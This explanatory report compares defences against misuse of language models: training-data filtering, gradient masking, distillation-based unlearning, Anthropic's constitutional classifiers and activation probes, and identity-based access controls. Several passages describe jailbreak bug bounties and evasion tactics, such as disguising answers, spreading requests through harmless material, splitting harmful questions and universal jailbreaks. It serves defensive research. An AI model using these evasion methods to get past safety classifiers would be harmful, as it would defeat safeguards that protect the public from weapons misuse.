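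With the best filter, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The team calls this a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That part fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 52.8 to 41.2 per cent, a reduction of about 42 per cent by Anthropic's measure. This figure is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because the studies covered different subjects and used different models. Still, the two results suggest that filters of quite different designs remove a good part of the tested knowledge but leave much of the multiple-choice score in place. Anthropic's model also began less than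 nine points above chance, so its score had little room to fall.

The studies differ mainly in what they tested afterwards. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt to future work, so their result supports the claim that filtering does little harm to other abilities, but not that its effect lasts. They also didn't publish their models or say how large they were, whereas EleutherAI released its models for others to attack. Both filters drop whole documents, including the harmless parts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens reduces the targeted capability just as much and does less harm to other abilities.

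Commercial developers may well do more filtering than they disclose. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that these companies keep pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training text for its open-weight model, but it did not publish a measurement of the effect.

### Selective gradient masking

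A filter depends entirely on its labels, because the model learns from any dangerous document the filter misses and loses any harmless one it flags. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed training on everything but controlling which weights learn from the dangerous part. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of each layer's weights for the dangerous subject and deletes those weights after training.

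The developer first uses a classifier to sort the text into three groups. Text goes into the first or second group only if the classifier is confident.

| Text | When the model makes its prediction | When training adjusts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved weights count as zero | Only the ordinary weights change |
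| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights change |

The name comes from the first row. Training calculates a gradient for every weight as usual, then sets the ordinary weights' gradients to zero before adjusting the weights. If a COBOL manual produced a gradient of 0.3 for an ordinary weight and 0.2 for a reserved one, the first would become 0 and the second would stay at 0.2. Training on the harmless text in the second row adjusts the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved weights later does little damage to the rest of the model.

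In practice, most of what an unlabelled COBOL manual teaches still ends up in the reserved weights, even though the manual can change any weight, as the third row shows. Labelled manuals have already taught the reserved weights to handle COBOL, so those weights contribute most to predicting the unlabelled manual and receive most of the adjustment. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different texts would adjust each group of weights with the masking switched off. They found that text on the unwanted subject would mainly adjust the reserved weights.

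They also measured how much of the targeted knowledge remained after deletion. In one experiment, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, deliberately leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. With a filter that missed the same text, the figure would be 100 per cent by definition, because the model would learn from all of it as usual.

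The missing labels in that experiment were random, which made the test easier than a real case, where a classifier might overlook a whole type of document. A second experiment used the natural errors of Wikipedia's topic classifier. The team trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It also made training less efficient, with a loss in general ability equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computing.

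The team then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to full recovery | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking nearly removes the capability rather than hiding it. The 92 million tokens amount to about two thirds of all the biology in the original training text, compared with about a tenth for RMU's 13 million.

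The masked model's small lead over the weak filter means less because the masked model also started out slightly worse at everything else. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability and found that the later part of the recovery was the same. The case for masking over filtering therefore rests more on its tolerance of bad labels than on extra durability. The experiments were also too small to show anything about weapons. A 254-million-parameter model can't answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so the team measured only how well it predicted text. They expect a masked model to use information in a prompt just as a filtered one does.

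Some of the same researchers have since tried a related design on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the labels were missing, deletion worked better than filtering, although Roland and colleagues leave open how it would handle labeling errors that aren't random. The removed subjects were also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the removed knowledge.

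### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation lets developers decide later which abilities to leave out. It means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, June 2025) showed that it can also leave unwanted abilities behind.

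Their first experiment helps explain why edits to a finished model so often fail. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. No unlearning method that works on outputs could produce a better result. Yet when the team fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of its earlier Korean ability.

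The team also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both imitating models were trained the same way, so the difference between them must come from their starting weights. A student with random weights starts with no Korean, and it can't learn an ability that its teacher never displays.

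In practice, developers don't have a perfect teacher that never saw the material, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered text. But the method needs a good teacher. In an arithmetic experiment meant to remove multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. The best method left its teacher with 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. The RMU model's student was correspondingly less robust, though still an improvement on its teacher.

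Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then uses distillation to repair the damage. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where N is a random number, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws a random number of −0.2 becomes 0.2 − 0.012 = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. The undamaged model then acts as the teacher until the damaged one has regained at least 95 per cent of its performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the training text once. More damage makes the result more robust and the repair longer.

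At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered text and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training text, because only the unlearning step uses them. These results come from small models that the team built for the purpose. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made unlearning more resistant to retraining but lowered MMLU by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but only a large developer has the computing power to confirm it.

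### What these methods need in advance

A developer can apply RMU to a finished model, look at the result and try again with different settings. Filtering doesn't allow this, because the developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and the largest commercial models take vastly more computing. A developer who later discovers that the filter missed a topic, or removed too much chemistry, has to repeat the training or fall back on editing the finished model. The same is true if a new form of misuse comes to light after release.

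With masking, the developer has to choose the subjects and label examples before training, but can wait until the end to decide whether to delete the reserved weights. With distillation, the developer can test the finished model before deciding what to remove, but then has to do a second large training run. A company that already plans to distil a model for its cheaper service would pay little extra to unlearn the dangerous material first. None of this helps a company that builds on somebody else's open weights and can't afford to train its own model, because it can only edit what it receives.

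A filter also gives every user the same gaps. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a second version for vetted virologists would need its own training run. The company has not used the modular method in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

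Even where a clean separation is possible, someone has to describe the unwanted subject well enough for a machine to recognise it. *Deep Ignorance* could draw on more than 24,000 papers that experts had already collected for WMDP. For a subject without such a collection, the developer would have to assemble one before training and guess which parts of the subject the finished model might make dangerous.

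## The case for leaving the capability and detecting misuse

A developer that relies on detection can wait until after training to decide what to forbid, and can change the rules later, because they are separate from the model. Vaccine researchers keep access to a model that knows virology, and the developer stops only the exchanges that look like weapons work. Supporters concede that no monitor catches everything, but argue that it doesn't have to, because serious misuse takes many exchanges and the developer can act after detecting any one of them.

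### Why a weak monitor may be enough

Greenblatt (2024), writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. He assumed that jailbreaks would keep working, since a decade of research on resisting such attacks had made only slow progress, and asked how the developer of a hosted model could still prevent catastrophic misuse.

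Greenblatt's main example is a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but has no top experts. He assumes that a model would help the group by standing in for an expert adviser over many hours, which would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. An automated monitor scores every query and answer, and specialists read the most suspicious ones. The company permanently bans anyone the specialists catch and reports them to the FBI.

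Suppose the specialists have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of queries, and each query from a skilled attacker has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. This monitor would be nearly useless for catching a single query. But if the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance that every query escapes review is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the developer catches the attacker about 99.4 per cent of the time.

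This result depends heavily on the number of queries. If the attacker needed only five good answers, the same monitor would catch them only 23 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. That may not hold for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, one way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. If the jailbreak gets past the monitor once, it may do so on every later query.

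Greenblatt proposes running several different monitors, some of which see only the question, only the answer or only a paraphrase, so that one disguise is unlikely to fool them all. Attackers also can't practise much on the real service, because failed attempts get them banned. They could practise on an imitation built from open-weight models, and he would have the developer's own testers try that. He would trust the system only if a team of biologists and language-model experts making about 50 varied queries had a very high chance of getting caught.

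A banned user can open another account, so Greenblatt would require a passport or similar proof of identity for access to advanced biology. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. At an escape rate of 0.6 per cent, 200 independent attackers would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. Greenblatt suggests that the company shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable if more than three investigations into attempts to build weapons are open at once.

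Detection doesn't have to be as reliable for cybercrime as for biology. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model would mostly make their work cheaper. Greenblatt estimates that a developer could keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than about 100,000 criminal queries through, whereas a few hundred might be too many in biology. But he doubts that a developer could keep cybercrime capabilities out of its main model, so monitoring would have to cover the main service, where identity checks may not be practical.

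For biology, Greenblatt's plan begins with disabling the capability. The developer would filter virology and synthetic biology out of the main model's training text, and offer them only through a separate, monitored service for users who need them. He argues that detection can be enough wherever legitimate users need the dangerous capability, but he doesn't oppose removal in general. He excludes open-weight models, and he notes that customer fine-tuning is a complication because it could give a model knowledge that its monitors lack.

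In the discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a commenter objected that a model with superhuman skill might give away something catastrophic in a handful of answers, and would also attract governments, which have far better attackers. Greenblatt agreed, but thought AI might have transformed the world before this became a problem. He suggested that a person could screen every request to narrow tools that reach this level earlier, such as one that designs proteins. The argument for weak monitors therefore holds only while an attacker needs a long conversation to get catastrophic help.

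Developers now remove users as Greenblatt described. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The case shows that monitoring can lead to action, but it doesn't show how many people monitoring misses. It also involved scientists, whereas Greenblatt was mainly thinking of people who lack expertise and need a lot of help.

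In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a procedure. A developer pays testers to attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The developer can repeat the estimate while the service runs and respond when the risk rises.

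### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers to filtering

Anthropic has looked into both approaches. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained why the company hadn't chosen data filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering would protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights if it worked.

But when Anthropic filtered out only text directly related to these weapons, the models' abilities in the area changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry text. He wasn't convinced the lower risk would outweigh the loss to science. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. He thought classifiers gave strong protection, worked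 for many kinds of threat and were easy to update against new jailbreaks. He limited this conclusion to chemical and biological weapons, and thought filtering might suit subjects with almost no legitimate use.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity. He was glad to see the account but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. He asked how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of related dual-use knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether the company had tried to repair the losses with further training on safe text, or had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. His team had found that replacing the deleted text with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

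O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had measured danger with textbook-style questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

Wei's account gives no figures, so it can't settle the disagreement. The company's published experiment is consistent with either view. Chen and colleagues removed a third of the above-chance score on WMDP, which is encouraging for a first attempt, but the filtered model kept the other two thirds. Wei and O'Brien also disagree less than they seem to, because Wei was explaining a choice about hosted models and O'Brien had tested small models meant for open release. O'Brien pointed out that developers of closed models can debate how much science to give up only because they have other safeguards, which are lost when a model is released openly.

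### From a written list to a trained classifier

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first version of the classifiers that Wei preferred. They are named after the "constitution" that defines what to block, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. For the COBOL ban, the list might permit the history of the language and advice on replacing old bank software, and forbid writing, correcting or translating COBOL programs.

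The developer needs many examples of each kind of content to train a classifier, and real examples of weapons queries are scarce. Sharma and colleagues therefore had language models write them:

1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests that cover every category on the list, both permitted and forbidden.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model discards any that turn out to be refusals.
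3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding the features of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The team adds a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, and fine-tunes a language model to tell the harmful examples from the rest.

The permitted half of the list matters as much as the forbidden half, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, without changing the main model.

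The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's whole prompt before the model answered. The output classifier read the answer without the prompt, and after each token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the threshold was 0.50 and the estimates for the first four tokens were 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, the answer would stop at the fourth token.

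The output classifier has to recognise harm early because users see an answer as the model writes it, and the developer can't take back what users have read. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on every opening portion of each answer, labelled by whether the complete answer was harmful. Early in training, the classifier's estimate of harm for each portion counted separately. Later, training gradually shifted to the highest estimate so far, which matches how the classifier is used, since one high estimate ends the answer.

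### How the first version performed

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions.

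On a sample of prompts from the programme, attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14 per cent of the time against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier lowered the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. The team then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons, with new thresholds and a much longer list of permitted content. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent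 to the computing needed to run the model. When the team applied the same improvements to the full range of weapons, the system wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of real traffic.

The best-known figures therefore come from two different systems. The one that people attacked for thousands of hours was impractical, and the paper tested the practical one only with automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a version meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants who got past at least one of the eight test questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and one entry was a successful universal jailbreak.

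Sharma and colleagues connected these results to real harm with reasoning much like Greenblatt's. They modelled a weapons project as a series of steps and assumed that an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, a figure based on their most successful participant. With ten independent steps, the attacker would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting detailed answers to all of them. The team presents the model as an illustration. Real attackers could ask again after a failure, and a partial answer may sometimes be enough.

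### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic replaced this design a year later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by looking for weaknesses in the old design. Some figures differ between published versions of the paper, and those given here come from the first, dated 8 January 2026.

The weaknesses they found arose because each of the two classifiers checked only half of the exchange, either the prompt or the answer. Some attacks spread a harmful request through harmless-looking material, which made it hard to detect in the prompt. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. These attacks often made the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 to 32.3 per cent, but another lowered it only to 49 per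 cent. Because the effect varied, the team warned that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, a single model that first reads the prompt alone, then rereads the answer together with the prompt as the answer grows. A classifier that has seen the user define a code word can recognise it much more easily in the answer.

In a new round of attacks with eight questions, the team counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five questions. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took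 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to read all the answers.

### The two-stage cascade

Almost all traffic is harmless, so the developer can save money by running the expensive classifier only where a cheap one sees something suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of exchanges, the average cost is

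c₁ + f·c₂

In the team's first cascade, a small classifier screened every exchange using about a third as much compute as the second stage, and passed on about 10 per cent. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77 per cent of this, so reducing its compute would save much more than reducing the second stage's by the same proportion.

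The first stage can also flag some harmless exchanges by mistake without causing much trouble. If it flags a student's chemistry question, the stronger classifier checks the exchange and will usually let it through, so the student may not notice anything. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because the stronger classifier never checks what the first stage has passed as safe.

### The linear probe

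Anthropic turned to probes to reduce the computation needed for the first stage. A probe reuses the activations the main model already computes for every token it reads or writes, instead of processing the text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper about similar monitors for Google's own models, traces the technique to a 2016 study by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to find out what information a network's layers contain.

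A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation **h** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability:

z = **w**·**h** + b

p(harmful) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant b. Suppose again that each activation is two numbers, (1, −2) for a token about virology and (3, 1) for a token from a Wikipedia article. With **w** = (0.5, −1.5) and b = −2, the virology token's total is 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The Wikipedia token's total is 1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −2, which gives 0.12.

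A real probe works on far longer lists of activations, and Anthropic's best probe combined those from every layer. Such a probe still needs very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion operations per token.

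They changed the probe's training in two ways. The first was to average the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm. If one token has a total of 10 and the other 15 each have −2, the average is −1.25 and the probability is 0.22. In deployment, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The other change deals with labels that apply to whole exchanges. A harmful conversation may start with a harmless paragraph, and a probe trained to label every token in it harmful would learn to flag harmless openings. The team therefore weighted each position by e^z, where z is the averaged total at that position, divided by the sum of e^z over all positions. If three positions have averaged totals of −2, −2 and 3, the last gets almost 99 per cent of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost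 no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still incurs a large penalty.

The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of successful jailbreaks in a collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

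Those attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. Anthropic argues that probes should be harder to fool than other classifiers, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activity. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, suggested that probes might instead be more vulnerable to direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. People could test this on the final system.

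### The combined system

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe.

To see what this saves, let the computing for the main model's own answer cost 100 units. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative costs of 0.1 for a probe and 25 for a large separate classifier. Running the classifier on everything would cost 25 units per exchange. If the probe passes on one exchange in twenty, the average cost is

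0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35

This is about one eighteenth as much. Nearly all of it now comes from the second stage, so the developer could almost halve the total by sending that stage only one exchange in forty, but the probe might then miss more attacks.

The same arithmetic explains the savings that Anthropic measured. The earlier cascade cost 0.43 times as much as running its second stage on all traffic. The new probe costs almost nothing to run and sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the second stage, so the ratio falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic puts the new system's total cost at about 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the version described in 2025.

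The paper compares all four designs. It gives computing costs relative to the pair of separate classifiers.

| System | Relative computing cost (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
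| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused one exchange in 2,000. The probe sent about 110 of every 2,000 exchanges to the second stage, which cleared more than 99 per cent of them.

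Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where Anthropic's later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is the reduction in compute.

The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker than the number of hours suggests, because it rests on very few successful attacks. Only one vulnerability was found in 198,000 queries, which is encouraging compared with the four or so expected at the old system's rate. But at the rate for the cascade without a probe, the expected number is fewer than two, which is too close to one to show that the probe helped. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for that earlier cascade, although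 they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Changing the rules after release

Wei's claim that classifiers are easy to update has since had some practical support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced a model whose safeguards send queries on some topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Greenblatt had suggested something similar, because a weaker model can still help an honest user whose query looks suspicious. Anthropic set the thresholds cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

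The two changes that followed would have been hard to make by filtering. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Five weeks later, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology. The size of the cut shows that the original setting was far too strict, and a developer that can loosen a safeguard this quickly can also loosen it too much.

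Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue for keeping safeguards separate from the main model, partly because this makes repairs easier. They considered building resistance into the model itself, as circuit breakers do, but this could have side effects on its other abilities, complicate its training and make it harder to patch.

Probes lack some of this flexibility. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed policy on cyber misuse to one model. To cover biological weapons, its developers would need new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. They hope eventually to build probes that accept a written description of what to detect, so that changing the policy wouldn't require a new probe.

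A company that keeps the safeguard separate also has to make sure it is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse in which the model's knowledge remained available but the classifiers meant to guard it were not in use.

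## The case for combining them and restricting access

Several researchers think a developer should choose defences based on who holds the weights and who is asking. A developer might disable a capability in the model whose weights it publishes, but keep that capability in a hosted model, where it monitors use and gives access only to certain users.

Restricting access can also mean keeping the weights private. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt argues that developers shouldn't release the weights of any model that would make biological weapons substantially easier to build until defences against such weapons are strong enough, or other steps in making them are hard enough.

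### The same question from two people

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) asks whether a model should explain which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs this information, but someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need it too.

Suppose a vaccine designer and an attacker ask a model the same question in the same words. If the developer has deleted the knowledge, neither gets an answer. A classifier that reads only text also has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them however the developer sets it. Reading the rest of the conversation helps only a little, because the user wrote that too, and anyone can claim to design vaccines. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones that a text classifier has no good reason to refuse. Making the model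 more resistant to jailbreaks doesn't solve this, since the attacker isn't using one.

Cybersecurity has the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that the abilities that help defenders find and fix weaknesses also help attackers exploit them. The company wants defenders to get these abilities before they become widely available. A developer that deletes them for everyone can't give defenders that early access.

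### Checking who the user is

Wybitul's remedy is to refuse such borderline questions by default and let users unlock subjects by proving something about themselves outside the chat. Before the service opens, the developer and outside experts sort a field into categories by risk. They split broad topics, such as handling a dangerous pathogen, into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece serves a harmless purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, because its schedules list the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. The developer then decides what proof each category requires. Wybitul gives an example for the biology of pathogens:

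| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

Commercial services can check a user's identity for a one-time fee of under $2. The check doesn't reveal the user's intentions, but it may deter some people and gives investigators a record to follow. A biosafety certificate shows that some authority already trusts the holder with dangerous material.

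Once the service is running, each exchange goes through the same steps:

1. The model begins to answer, and the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
2. If the category is restricted, the system looks up whether the user has supplied the necessary proof.
3. A user who has supplied it gets the answer.
4. For anyone else, the system refuses if it is confident about the category, and tells the user which proof would unlock the answer. If it is unsure, it can let the model finish but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it.

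The system still has to recognise the category. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this, including training a separate model for each group of users and using a classifier like Anthropic's. Separate models would be very robust, because a model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have, but if users could unlock five subjects in any combination, the developer would need 32 models. A classifier is more practical, but developers often make classifiers less capable than the main model to avoid delays, and attackers can exploit the difference.

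The third way is to divide one model into modules by combining UNDO, the damage-and-repair method described above, with training that confines each subject to its own module. The system would check the user's permissions whenever the virology module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but lose access to the model's virology knowledge. Wybitul presents this as an untested idea. Roland and colleagues have since used removable modules to show that a developer can confine a subject to one part of a small model.

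Whichever method the developer uses, the system has to recognise virology, which is easier than an ordinary misuse classifier's task of telling whether somebody is planning an attack. But access control that relies on a separate classifier also has that classifier's weaknesses. If a user disguises an answer well enough that the classifier doesn't recognise it as virology, the system won't require a certificate.

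### What verification costs and what it misses

The proposal is most attractive for questions that models currently refuse. If the developer asks for proof only for those questions, honest users lose nothing, because those who don't provide it get the same refusal as before. Safety need not suffer either, if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers.

Restricting answers that anyone can get today is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that a crude system requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. That average understates the burden on the people most affected. Most users would never notice the system, but an immunology student might run into it every day and, under the example above, would need a biosafety certificate to discuss something immunology courses teach.

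Some honest researchers live in countries that don't issue the right certificates, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. The system also links people's real names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Users can also switch to a competitor. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal imagined a biology student who gets banned by mistake and moves to a company with looser rules, perhaps even paying more. This would matter less if every developer ran similar checks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "know your customer" measures, in which companies verify who their users are, more strictly when the risk is higher.

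A credential also doesn't show what its holder intends to do. Some scientists like those Anthropic blocked in September 2026 would presumably pass a credential check, so developers still need to monitor verified users.

### One model for the public and one for specialists

In his reply to Jerry Wei of Anthropic, Kyle O'Brien proposed a simpler arrangement with only two models. It assumes that a dangerous capability is useful to a fairly small number of scientists and that most of the misuse risk comes from the general public.

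The developer pretrains one model on filtered text and makes a copy near the end of pretraining. The original gets the usual later training and becomes the public model. O'Brien expects it to serve more than 99 per cent of users and to have enough biology for perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The developer trains the copy further on the documents the filter removed and any other sensitive material, before giving it the same later training. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, can use the copy.

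The scheme depends on a filtered model being able to learn the missing subject if it gets enough text. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but here it lets the developer make a specialist version without starting again. If the filter removed about 8 per cent of the text, roughly the share of documents that the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped, training on the removed text once would add less than a tenth to the cost of pretraining. This partly answers Anthropic's complaint that a developer who filters needs a second training run to serve vetted virologists, though O'Brien only suggested the scheme and reported no test of it.

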